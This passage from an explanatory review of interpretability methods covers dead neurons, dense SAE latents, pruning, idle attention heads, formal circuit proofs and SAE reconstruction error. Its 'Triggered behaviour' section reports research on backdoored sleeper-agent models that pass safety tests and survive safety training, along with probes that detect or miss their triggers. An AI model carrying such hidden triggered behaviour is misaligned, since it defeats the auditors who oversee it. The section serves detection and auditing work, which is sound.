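Fine-tuning may explain part of this. In a control model that Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned with normalisation left in place, the three neurons' effects were weaker than in the original model but did not disappear. In the model without normalisation, the neurons kept their large weights but could no longer affect the output by the same route.

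Baroni and colleagues infer that normalisation "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". On text filtered to exclude unusual tokens, the four sizes of GPT-2 without normalisation had an average loss 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best comparison model. Yet all the altered models became overconfident, and the average entropy of GPT-2 Medium's predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53. This matters to anyone who uses a model's probabilities to decide when to trust it. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the loss of the entropy neurons explains only part of the overconfidence.

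The experiment shows that, judged by average loss, the models can do without normalisation after fine-tuning. The original models may still have relied on it heavily, since removing all of it at once broke them beyond repair. The fine-tuned models also kept a small gap in loss that further fine-tuning never closed.

### Dense latents

Entropy neurons are hard to explain from the text that activates them, and so are some SAE latents. Most latents are rarely active, but some, called dense latents, are active on 10% to 50% of tokens, and people who read those tokens often see no common theme. Researchers have disagreed about whether dense latents represent something in the model or result from a fault in the SAE's training.

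In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this by retraining. They found the subspace spanned by the dense latents of an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. They deleted this subspace from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead deleted the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents appeared as before. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

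The experiment shows that dense latents come from something in the activations, because they should have come back in the first case too if SAE training produced them regardless of what the activations contained. It does not show that the model uses that part of the activations, because an SAE would also learn dense latents from a signal that is always present but that no later component uses.

An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that SAEs trained from different random starts find much the same dense subspace but different individual latents within it. Dense latents also tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A latent's strength cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. A researcher who labels each latent separately may therefore be interpreting an arbitrary choice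 of axes.

Sun and colleagues sorted some of the dense latents in Gemma 2 2B into six classes.

| Class | What the latents track | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or context | correlation with distance |
| Context-binding | which of the ideas in the current text is active | steering changes what the model writes |
| Null space | directions that the final matrix barely reads | ablating some of them changes entropy |
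| Alphabet | first letter of the next token | tokens that the latent promotes or suppresses |
| Meaningful-word | nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to other words | part of speech predicts activation |
| Principal component | direction in which activations vary most | alignment with that direction |

The evidence is stronger for some classes of latents than for others. A correlation with position shows only that the information is present. Sun and colleagues report interventions on the model's behaviour only for the context-binding and null-space latents.

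The context-binding latents seem to change meaning from one text to another. One pair of opposite latents separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards one latent or the other and used a second language model to judge which latent's examples the resulting text resembled. For the pairs that responded best, the result was unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. A researcher who collects top-activating examples from many documents would therefore probably see no pattern. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that each latent has one general meaning that people find hard to recognise.

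Null-space latents make up about 40% of the dense latents in the layer 25 SAE. The text that activates them shows no clear pattern, and the tokens they promote are mostly odd fragments that the model rarely saw in training. Sun and colleagues removed the variation along each latent's direction and measured the change in entropy. Some null-space latents had a much larger effect than randomly chosen latents. For the pair with the strongest effect, freezing the normalisation removed most of the change, as it does for entropy neurons. Other null-space latents had a negligible effect on entropy, and their role is still unknown.

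Sun and colleagues say they have explained less than half of all dense latents. They don't claim the rest are meaningful, and they suspect some are noisy mixtures of rarer features. Their title is therefore stronger than their evidence, which shows that dense latents come from the activations and that some affect the model's behaviour.

### Training dense latents away

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue for discouraging dense latents during training. They point out that the standard sparsity penalty depends only on how many latents are active on an average token, so it does not distinguish a dictionary whose latents are all rare from one in which a few very frequent latents offset many very rare ones.

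They added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency. If pᵢ is the share of tokens on which latent i is active and s is a chosen frequency scale, the penalty is proportional to

Σ pᵢ + (1/s) Σ pᵢ²

With s = 0.1, a single latent that is active on half of all tokens contributes 0.5 + 0.25/0.1 = 3.0 to the new penalty. Five latents that are each active on a tenth of all tokens contribute 5 × (0.1 + 0.01/0.1) = 1.0 in total. The standard penalty is 0.5 in both cases, but the new one is three times as high for the single latent.

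Smith and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on a larger Gemma 2 model. The new penalty largely eliminated dense latents and made reconstruction slightly worse at a given level of sparsity. To measure interpretability, they asked a language model to describe each latent from examples and then use the description to predict the latent's activation on new text. The scores showed no clear pattern when all latents were weighted equally. When they gave frequent latents more weight, SAEs trained with the new penalty tended to score better than the standard version.

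Weighting by frequency makes sense because an unweighted average can mislead. Smith and colleagues imagine an SAE in which a few uninterpretable latents reconstruct every activation, while thousands of others each respond to a particular pair of words. Its unweighted average interpretability score would be excellent, even though the easily labelled latents would explain almost nothing about the activations.

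A higher score still doesn't show that the new SAE describes the model better. In the discussion of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, which covers the penalty, one reader objected that dense latents might be the axes of a signal that is present most of the time. Splitting them into rarer latents could then improve the score while making the description less accurate. The researchers replied that this was plausible. They had already warned that the penalty might replace one uninterpretable dense latent with several rarer ones that are no easier to interpret, and they offered the method as an idea to build on.

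Google has since added a similar penalty on high-frequency latents when training the SAEs in *Gemma Scope 2*, a large public release for the Gemma 3 models (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that the penalty prevented such latents from forming. A researcher who finds no dense latents in these SAEs therefore can't conclude that Gemma 3 has no dense signals. Any such signals would have to be spread over latents that fire less often or left in the reconstruction error.

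### Pruning and layer removal

The strongest evidence that much of a network can be removed comes from pruning, in which developers delete weights, neurons or whole layers to reduce the computation needed to run a model. In *SparseGPT* (2023), Frantar and Alistarh set at least half the weights of several large language models to zero, with little loss of accuracy and no retraining.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues removed entire layers in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024). They deleted the block of consecutive layers that least changed the direction of the residual stream, then briefly fine-tuned what remained. Scores on question-answering benchmarks hardly fell until the researchers had removed a large share of the layers, up to half in some models, and then dropped sharply.

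After the fine-tuning, the loss on ordinary text rose smoothly as Gromov and colleagues removed more layers, without the sudden drop in performance that they saw on the benchmarks. A multiple-choice benchmark records only which option has the highest probability. If the probability of the right answer falls from 0.9 to 0.4 and no other option exceeds 0.3, the score stays the same, although the loss on that question rises from 0.11 to 0.92. The removed layers therefore had an effect that the benchmark scores did not show.

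Fine-tuning after pruning makes the result even harder to interpret, because the remaining weights can learn to do some of what the deleted layers did. Good performance then shows that a smaller network can do the task, but the deleted layers may still have contributed in the original.

### Damage concentrated on a few inputs

Even a sensitive measure can hide damage if researchers average it over many inputs. Hooker, Courville and colleagues showed this for image classifiers in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019). Overall accuracy barely changed after pruning, but the damage was much greater for some classes and individual images than for others. To separate the effect of pruning from chance differences between training runs, they trained many networks with and without pruning and compared each group's most common answer for each image. The images on which the two groups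 disagreed were often atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled, and people also found them harder to classify. Average accuracy would likewise hide the loss of neuron C in the small network, because C matters only for a rare input.

Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues found a similar problem for language models in *Compressing LLMs* (2023). Researchers usually judge pruned language models by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss. Pruning methods that barely raised perplexity made models much worse at tasks that depend on detailed knowledge, sometimes after removing only 25% to 30% of the weights. Particular facts matter for only a small share of the tokens in ordinary text, so a model can lose many facts with little effect on its average loss.

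Removing normalisation from GPT-2 gives an extreme example. Baroni and colleagues tested the largest model on The Pile, a varied collection of text, and on a filtered version without sequences containing tokens absent from their fine-tuning data, such as certain control characters.

| GPT-2 XL | Original | Without normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss, filtered text | 2.37 | 2.40 |
| Mean loss, all text | 2.44 | 130.22 |
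| Median loss, all text | 1.01 | 1.09 |

On the filtered text, removing normalisation seems almost harmless. On the full collection, the mean loss is more than fifty times higher, but the median has hardly changed because almost all the damage comes from a very small number of samples. Baroni and colleagues attribute this damage to extreme overconfidence on those samples. In the image example, by contrast, the mean did not show the damage, because a wrong answer can count as only one error.

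### Single weights that a model cannot lose

Pruning results describe the weights that researchers chose to remove, and most methods try to choose unimportant ones. Yu, Wang and colleagues looked for important ones in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), and found that setting a single weight in Llama-7B to zero destroyed the model's ability to write coherent text. Perplexity rose about a thousandfold, equivalent to an increase of 6.9 in average loss, and accuracy on standard tests fell to the level of guessing. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights did far less harm.

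The loss of a critical weight would show up on any ordinary measure, but an auditor may never test that weight. Pruning half of a model's weights successfully doesn't show that any particular weight in the other half is safe to remove, and neither does testing a random sample. If one weight in 7 billion is critical, an auditor who tests a million weights at random has a one in 7,000 chance of including it.

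## Components that stay silent on the inputs tested

The fourth premise behind a null result is that the test inputs included those on which the component matters. This is hardest to check when the component was silent throughout the test. Many neurons output exactly zero when their weighted sum is negative, so ablating one by setting its output to zero changes nothing on those inputs. The ablation then shows only that the neuron was silent, which can be observed without it.

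A neuron that stays silent on the inputs tested may be unable to activate on any input, like neuron E in the small network described earlier, or it may activate rarely, like neuron C, which responds only to the input (1,1). A researcher who never tries (1,1) can't tell C from E from their activations alone.

### Dead neurons

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, counted silent neurons in OPT, a family of language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They ran the models on over 20 million tokens of text, including encyclopedia articles, mathematics, legal documents, medical abstracts and code. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never activated. They called such neurons dead. Larger models had more dead neurons, and nearly all of them were in the first half of the network.

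Voita and colleagues noted that the dead neurons might respond to patterns too rare to appear in their collection. Some of their other results make this plausible. In the layers with the most dead neurons, the remaining neurons activated most rarely. The largest model had 5,351 neurons that each detected only a few tokens, usually variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather". A similar detector for a word missing from the 20 million tokens would look dead. Other neurons activated only at the first few positions of a text, whatever it was about. A researcher who skipped the opening tokens would have counted these neurons as dead.

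Training can leave a neuron permanently silent. Once a neuron no longer activates on any of the training text, small changes to its input weights don't affect the loss, so gradient descent doesn't adjust those weights to make it active again.

The OPT counts are old and hard to repeat on many later language models, whose neurons use smooth functions that almost never output exactly zero, so a researcher has to choose a threshold. For image models, *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) counted a neuron as dead if its activation stayed below 0.01 on all the test images. Among the layers it examined, those in convolutional networks (an older design for image models) had no dead neurons, and those in two vision transformers had 5% to 7%. In a third vision transformer, every neuron in the last block was dead, and deleting the block did not affect accuracy.

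Most neurons that are silent on one input are active on another. *Sharing Matters* (2024) found that under 10% of a language model's inactive neurons stayed inactive across all the examples in a test of factual recall, and therefore urged caution in pruning.

Researchers who train SAEs count dead latents in a similar way. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts a latent as dead if it stays silent for 10,000 training steps, or 10 to 50 million tokens. It also reports counts for single batches but calls them noisy, because rare features often look dead in one batch. A dead latent is an unused entry in the SAE's dictionary, so these counts don't show which parts of the model itself are silent.

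### Attention heads that idle

An attention head's attention weights always add up to 1, so it can't switch off as simply as a neuron can. It can still contribute almost nothing by putting most of its weight on a token from which it extracts a vector close to zero. Such a token, usually the first in the text, is called an attention sink. According to *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026), about 60% of all attention in the language model Mistral-7B goes to sinks.

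Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) explained this behaviour in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* using a small transformer trained on an artificial language. After 61 of the characters, the next one followed fixed probabilities, but after the other three, the text repeated whichever character had come just before that one. The MLP learned the probabilities and the single head learned the copying. The head stayed inactive on the 61 characters because copying anything there would have made the prediction worse.

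The same pattern appears in Llama 2-7B, where one head in layer 16 is inactive on Wikipedia articles but active on code from GitHub. Setting its output to zero clearly raised the loss on code but hardly changed it on Wikipedia. A researcher who tested only prose would conclude that this head does nothing. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes other heads that contribute only to non-English text, code or particular topics.

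Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, measured how many heads are inactive at once. They ran 14 language models on a multiple-choice benchmark and set the outputs of heads that seemed inactive to zero. On average, they could do this to over 12% of the heads while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. The best way to identify inactive heads was usually to compare the size of each head's output with that of others in its layer. Selecting heads by their attention to the first token identified under 5% of heads as inactive.

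Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose the heads afresh for each input, so the 12% figure doesn't mean that 12% of the heads are useless. If a different 12% were inactive each time, the model could still need every head on some input. Selecting heads by their attention to the first token gave unstable results. In one model, the apparently inactive heads were concentrated in later layers on one benchmark and in early layers on another. When heads were selected by output size, the percentage in each layer was similar across three benchmarks, though the heads themselves may have differed. None of the benchmarks consisted of code, the input on which the Llama head is active.

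### How much a sample can rule out

Suppose a researcher ablates a component on n randomly chosen inputs and sees no effect on any of them. If the component matters on a share p of inputs, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%. It is roughly 3/n. With 10,000 inputs, the limit is about 3 in 10,000. If the model receives a million inputs a day, the component could still matter on about 300 of them.

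| Inputs tested with no effect | 95% upper limit | Inputs affected per million, at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

A component that matters on one input in 100,000 has a 90% chance of showing no effect in 10,000 tests. If the model processes a million inputs a day, it would still use that component about ten times a day.

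The limit applies to one component at a time. If 1,000 components each mattered on 3 inputs in 10,000, about 50 would show no effect in 10,000 tests. To be 95% confident about all 1,000 at once, the researcher has to raise the limit for each to about 1 in 1,000 inputs.

The calculation also assumes that the inputs are independent, and neighbouring tokens are not. A neuron that responds to a topic will probably be active throughout a document on that topic or not at all, so the number of documents matters more than the number of tokens. Voita and colleagues used 20 million tokens, which fill only about 10,000 windows of 2,048 tokens, the most that OPT can process at once. Counting windows gives a limit of about 3 in 10,000, instead of the 3 in 20 million that counting tokens would give.

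The limit holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs, and testing more samples of the same kind doesn't change that. We would learn very little about the Llama head's role in code by testing it on ten thousand Wikipedia articles. The limit also doesn't cover prompts written by someone trying to make a model misbehave, because that person doesn't choose them at random.

### Triggered behaviour

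Developers can train a model to behave normally on almost every input but differently when the input contains a particular trigger, and so can someone who tampers with the training data. Components that serve only the triggered behaviour may then give null results on every test an auditor runs. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) found that such behaviour can survive standard safety training, including training in which developers provoke the unwanted behaviour and penalise it. That last method could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that these models can pass standard safety evaluations because the trigger may be ordinary context, such as a date.

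Some detection methods work only if the researcher already knows the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes linear probes trained on labelled examples of clean and triggered inputs. An auditor who doesn't know whether a trigger exists has no such examples.

Anthropic's *Probes Catch Sleeper Agents* reports a method that avoids this requirement. The researchers built probes from a model's activations on general question-and-answer pairs, such as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered once with "yes" and once with "no". They used no information about the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The probes separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered prompt would score higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one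 over 99% of the time. The method worked for several base models, triggers and harmful behaviours.

The researchers did not need the trigger to build the probe, but the probe can only detect a triggered prompt when one arrives, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to establishing beforehand that it is safe. False alarms could also be a problem. At a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary prompts, a million such prompts a day would produce 10,000 false alarms.

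It is disputed whether the result applies to models that were not built for the test. Anthropic, which had deliberately trained its models to misbehave, raised this question itself. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* suggests that simple probes may have succeeded because the test models were too simple. According to a LessWrong post about *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that paper claims that simple probes do not generalise to deception that a model learns in training without anyone intending it.

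A probe can miss a trigger. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a harmless one, a short Latin phrase that developers planted during training to make a model switch from English to French. Probes that identify the language of the text still classified the triggered activations as English through the middle and later layers, even though interventions showed that the trigger's signal was present and affected the output. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because Anthropic's probes tested for a sign that the model was about to misbehave, which turned out to be prominent in its models, while the language probes tested for French. An auditor who doesn't know what a hidden behaviour is may easily test for the wrong thing.

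*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that finds prompts resembling a trigger. In one test model, whose planted trigger was a tag about deployment, the method ranked a group of deployment-related phrases first. In another, whose planted trigger was archaic text, it found requests phrased as archaic role-play. None of these prompts set off the hidden behaviour, so they only give an auditor a lead to follow.

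### Reading the weights

Researchers can avoid sampling altogether if they can prove something from the weights. In the standard design that Guo and colleagues write out, an MLP neuron reads the stream only after normalisation. Its activation is

max(0, w · x + b)

where x is the normalised stream, w is the neuron's input weights and b is a constant. If the stream has d numbers, normalisation gives x a length of at most √d. (A learned rescaling usually follows, but we can absorb it into w and b.) The product w · x can therefore never exceed ‖w‖√d, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. If b is below −‖w‖√d, the neuron can't activate on any input.

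Suppose d is 10,000 and ‖w‖ is 1. A neuron with b below −100 is then silent on every input. It also stays silent no matter which other components the researcher ablates, because normalisation still limits the length of x. It is therefore inert in the strongest sense described earlier.

The proof will probably miss many neurons that are silent in practice. With d = 10,000 and ‖w‖ = 1, a vector in a random direction typically gives a product between −2 and 2, so a neuron with b = −10 could be silent on nearly all text. But some vectors of the right length would activate it, and the calculation can't show whether any text produces one.

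The weights can also suggest which inputs to try. A neuron's output vector is fixed, so a researcher can multiply it by the final matrix to see which tokens the neuron would promote or suppress, even if it has never activated. Voita and colleagues did this for the token-detecting neurons in OPT. The one for "weather" promotes "patterns" and "conditions" and suppresses "weather" itself. Over 80% of the token detectors suppress the tokens that activate them. If some dead neurons are detectors for rare words, the tokens they suppress most strongly would be good to test first. This method can only provide guesses, because later components also read the output of a neuron in an early layer, and the final matrix may therefore misrepresent what that neuron does.

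### Circuits guaranteed over a region

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) search for circuits that provably match the model on every input in a region. They use a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a network's output meets a condition for all inputs of a given kind. They join the circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input, and the verifier must prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a tolerance δ.

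The region consists of all images that differ from one of a few chosen images by at most a small amount at each pixel. Hadad and colleagues define two guarantees:

- **Input robustness.** With everything outside the circuit frozen at fixed values, the circuit stays within δ of the full network on every image in the region.
- **Patching robustness.** On the chosen images, the circuit stays within δ of the full network when the components outside it take any set of values that an image in the region would produce.

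Patching robustness bears more directly on unexplained components, because it covers a whole range of replacement values instead of just zero or the mean.

The experiments covered networks that recognise handwritten digits, photographs of objects and traffic signs, and one that estimates an aircraft's position from runway images. The components were single neurons for the digits, and filters (pattern detectors that scan an image) for the rest. The comparison was the same search with each circuit checked only on the chosen images. The table gives the results for input robustness.

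| Task | Components in network | Average circuit size, checked on chosen images | Share that held over the region | Average circuit size, proven | Average time to find proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| Digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| Runway | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

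Most circuits that matched the network on the chosen images failed on some slightly different ones. Proven circuits needed only about one to three more components on average, so a few components that looked unnecessary on the chosen images mattered on similar ones. The ordinary search checked only three images per circuit, so the experiment doesn't show how well a search would do if it checked thousands of altered images, which would still take much less time than a proof.

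In the classification tasks, the guarantee also covers only the logit of the correct class. A component outside the circuit could raise the logit of a wrong class, and even change the network's answer, without violating the guarantee.

### Four notions of a minimal circuit

A circuit can be minimal in several senses, though people often take the components outside a minimal circuit to be unnecessary. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four senses and illustrate them with a network of six components that read two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Component v₁ copies x₂, while v₂ and v₃ both copy x₁. Components v₄ and v₅ both output 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1, and v₆ always outputs 0. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of components output 1. Since v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, the network's output always equals x₂.

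| Notion | A faithful circuit qualifies if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one of its components breaks it | all six |
| Locally minimal | removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

Hadad and colleagues use the first five components as their example of a quasi-minimal circuit, but removing any one of them breaks the circuit, so it is also locally minimal. The full network shows the difference better, because it still works without v₆.

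In the locally minimal circuit, v₂ and v₃ each look essential, but the circuit still works if both are removed, because all they do is cancel each other out. The subset-minimal circuit leaves out v₁, which would be sufficient on its own, so even a provably minimal circuit can leave out working components. Only v₆ is inert in every combination.

Stronger forms of minimality take more checks to establish. For a network of N components, a quasi-minimal circuit takes about log N checks, and a locally minimal one may take about N². A single pass that discards components one at a time reaches a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a faithful circuit always leaves it faithful. This condition fails in the example, where v₁ is faithful but v₁ and v₂ together are not. Hadad and colleagues prove that it holds when a circuit has both guarantees, the patching region includes the input region,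 and any mixture of activations from different images in the patching region could also come from a single image there. The last requirement is hard to meet because components that process the same image tend to vary together.

To find the smallest circuit, Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal breaks the full network. If adding components never breaks a faithful circuit, the smallest faithful circuit is the smallest set that includes at least one member of every blocking set. In the small network with the backup neurons A and B, the smallest blocking sets are C alone, H alone, and A and B together. The smallest circuit is therefore C, H and either A or B. The search shows that A and B can replace each other.

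The networks in these experiments had between 8 and 72 components, whereas GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons. The time needed for exact verification can grow exponentially with network size, and some checks timed out even on these small networks. Language is also harder to handle than images because a token can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can, only replaced by another token. A region around a prompt's embeddings would consist mostly of vectors that don't correspond to any text, and a prompt with a trigger added could lie well outside that region.

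## What a decomposition leaves over

Dead neurons and idle heads are fixed parts of the model, but an SAE's reconstruction error is just the model's activation minus the SAE's version of it. If the SAE reconstructs a value of 5 as 3, the error is 2, and the dictionary has probably missed something in the model. If it reconstructs 5 as 7, the error is −2, and nothing in the model corresponds to it, because the SAE added something that was not there. Finding out what the error does therefore requires separating what the SAE missed from what it added.

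### Why a small remainder can matter

Researchers usually report the size of the remainder as the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

FVU = (variance of e) / (variance of x)

Here x is the activation, e is the error, and the variance of a vector is the sum of the variances of its coordinates over many tokens. The FVU is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for an SAE that always outputs the average activation.

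A low FVU doesn't guarantee that the model will behave normally when it runs on the reconstruction. Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates. The first is +10 or −10 and the second is +1 or −1, each equally often, so the total variance is 101. Later layers use the sign of the second coordinate to choose between a singular and a plural verb.

| | First coordinate | Second coordinate | FVU | Choice of verb |
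|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE 1 | exact | always 0 | 1% | guesswork |
| SAE 2 | 9 or −9 | exact | 1% | unaffected |

The FVU is 1/101 in both cases, but only the first SAE removes what the model needs.

A more direct test is to run the model on the reconstruction and measure its loss. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, define a common score of this kind, called loss recovered. If L is the normal loss, L_SAE the loss with the reconstruction in place, and L_zero the loss when the activation is set to zero, then

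loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L) / (L_zero − L)

This score can also look better than it should, because zeroing a whole layer's activation raises the loss so much. If the loss is 2.0 for the original model, 2.3 with the SAE inserted and 12.0 with the activation zeroed, the SAE recovers 97% of the loss. But a rise of 0.3 means that the model typically assigns the right token about a quarter less probability. O'Neill and colleagues cite an OpenAI experiment in which inserting an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4 raised its loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

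The FVU can improve while the reconstruction gets worse for the model. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a research log, reports this for the middle layers of models when the number of active latents stays fixed. As scale increases, the variance of the activations grows, so the same error becomes a smaller fraction of it. If the variance of the activations rises from 50 to 500 and that of the error from 5 to 10, the FVU falls from 10% to 2% although the error has doubled. The log is informal and does not present this as a general scaling law, but the result is a good reason to judge an SAE mainly by its effect on the model's loss.

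### Predicting the error

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the remainder itself, which they call dark matter. A peer-reviewed journal published the paper in 2025. They examined 329 publicly available SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 247,000 activations. They fitted simple predictors on 150,000 of those activations and tested them on the rest.

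They first tried to predict the squared length of the error from a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. This may seem unlikely to work, since a squared length isn't a weighted sum. But suppose an error consists of two missing features on perpendicular axes, one with strength 2 when present and the other with strength 3. The possible errors and their squared lengths are

- (0, 0), with squared length 0
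- (2, 0), with squared length 4
- (0, 3), with squared length 9
- (2, 3), with squared length 13

Multiplying the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 3 gives exactly the right answer each time. So if the error is mostly a sum of nearly perpendicular features that are either present or absent, a weighted sum should predict the error's size well.

Engels and colleagues report that weighted sums of the activation's entries predicted 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's size for every SAE, although their layer-by-layer results show lower values in the first few and last few layers. Except in the first few layers, the activation predicted the error's size much better than simpler information such as the token's identity.

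They then used a matrix to predict the whole error vector from the activation. The predictions accounted for 15% to 72% of the error's variation, with lower shares for SAEs that had more latents or more latents active at once. The cosine of the angle between the predicted error and the activation was only about 0.5. If the matrix were just correcting for reconstructions that come out too short, the two would point in the same direction and the cosine would be 1.

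In a third test, Engels and colleagues multiplied a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant, and this predicted a larger SAE's error well. Larger SAEs therefore fail mostly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

These results are hard to reconcile with the remainder being formless noise. If an SAE misses a direction d, the error contains (x · d)d, which is a linear function of x. If a large share of the error is linearly predictable from x, that therefore suggests the SAE has missed whole directions. As with dense latents, though, this doesn't show that the model uses those directions, and Engels and colleagues list Gaussian noise among the things an SAE might fail to learn.

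### Linear and nonlinear error

To find out whether the remainder affects the model, Engels and colleagues split it into a linear error, which their matrix predicts, and a nonlinear error, which is the rest. In layer 20 of the larger Gemma model, they replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction plus only one of these parts. Both parts affected the loss on this text. Each removed a share of the extra loss roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear error may have removed slightly more than expected.

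This doesn't show that the nonlinear error is a working part of the original model. In the example where the SAE reconstructs 5 as 7, putting back the error of −2 would improve the model's predictions, but only by undoing the SAE's mistake. Engels and colleagues suspect that much of the nonlinear error is of this kind. In their account, the remainder has three sources:

- features that the dictionary has not learned yet
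- dense content, which a sum of a few latents cannot represent
- errors that the SAE introduces when it estimates the features it has learned

They think the linear error consists mostly of the first two and the nonlinear error mostly of the third. To check this, they treated an SAE's reconstructions as if they were the model's activations, so they knew every feature in them. They then added noise either to these artificial activations, to imitate dense content, or to the SAE's output, to imitate introduced error. Their estimate of introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the noise in the output and at 0.14 with the noise in the activations. But when they built the artificial activations from random vectors, the method failed even without added noise. The estimates therefore depend on real activations being built much like an SAE's reconstructions.

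Two other comparisons suggest that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features than the linear error. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on the two parts, which left 54% of the variance unexplained in the linear error and 59% in the nonlinear error. The latents from the linear error also scored about 5 percentage points higher on an automated test of interpretability. Both differences are modest, and the nonlinear error also yielded some interpretable latents.

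In the middle layers, the linear error shrank as the dictionary grew, but the nonlinear error stayed a roughly constant share of the activation's variance. In other layers, the nonlinear share fell somewhat with dictionary size, though few SAEs were available there. If the pattern in the middle layers continues, a larger dictionary with the same sparsity would never remove the nonlinear error. A better procedure for choosing the strengths of the latents reduced the total FVU by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

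O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on medical text alone, about 50 million tokens of examination questions and similar material. On layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models, these SAEs explained 15% to 20% more variance than public ones trained on general text, and recovered more of the loss. Their latents included one for infectious mononucleosis and one for sensations of taste, whereas many latents in the general SAEs responded to words such as "often". This supports the view that part of what a general SAE leaves unexplained consists of features its dictionary had no room for.

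O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the specialised SAEs leave a smaller remainder, a larger share of which is nonlinear. But in their measurements, nonlinear error as a fraction of the activation's total variance was also higher for the medical SAEs. To take invented numbers, a general SAE might leave 20% of the variance as linear error and 10% as nonlinear error, and a medical one 2% and 12%. The total falls from 30% to 14%, but the nonlinear part, which nobody knows how to reduce, grows. The medical SAEs may be introducing more error of their own. Either way, the result doesn't support O'Neill and colleagues' further claim that a specialised SAE of reasonable size can learn every feature its subject requires.

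### Are SAE errors unusually harmful?

More worryingly, Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that an SAE's errors in GPT-2 small's residual stream moved the next-token probabilities two to four and a half times as much as random errors of the same size. He called the SAE's errors pathological. To compare them, he replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, then with random points at the same distance from the original activations. He measured the change in probabilities by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

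How an SAE's error compares with a random error depends on how the random error is chosen. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose there are 1,000 dimensions and nearly all the variation lies in 20 of them. On average, only 2% of a random vector's squared length lies in those 20 dimensions. Most of a random error therefore falls where activations hardly vary, and changes there may have little effect on later layers. An SAE's error is more likely to fall where activations vary more.

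Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, therefore looked for a fairer baseline. Earlier work had moved the current activation x towards another activation x′. But

x + α(x′ − x) = (1 − α)x + αx′

so this also removes part of the current activation, which an SAE's error need not do. Lee and Heimersheim instead took two other activations, x₁ and x₂, and moved x along the difference x₁ − x₂. In a second version, they used artificial activations with the same pattern of variation as real ones.

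On about 2 million tokens of web text, both baselines had a much larger effect than random directions, and usually one close to that of the SAE's errors. At layer 6, the errors of most SAEs had nearly the same effect as the artificial version. The match varied considerably between layers, and Lee and Heimersheim compared averages, which may hide differences between tokens. They tested only GPT-2 small, so their reply removes most of Gurnee's evidence for that model but leaves the question open for other models.

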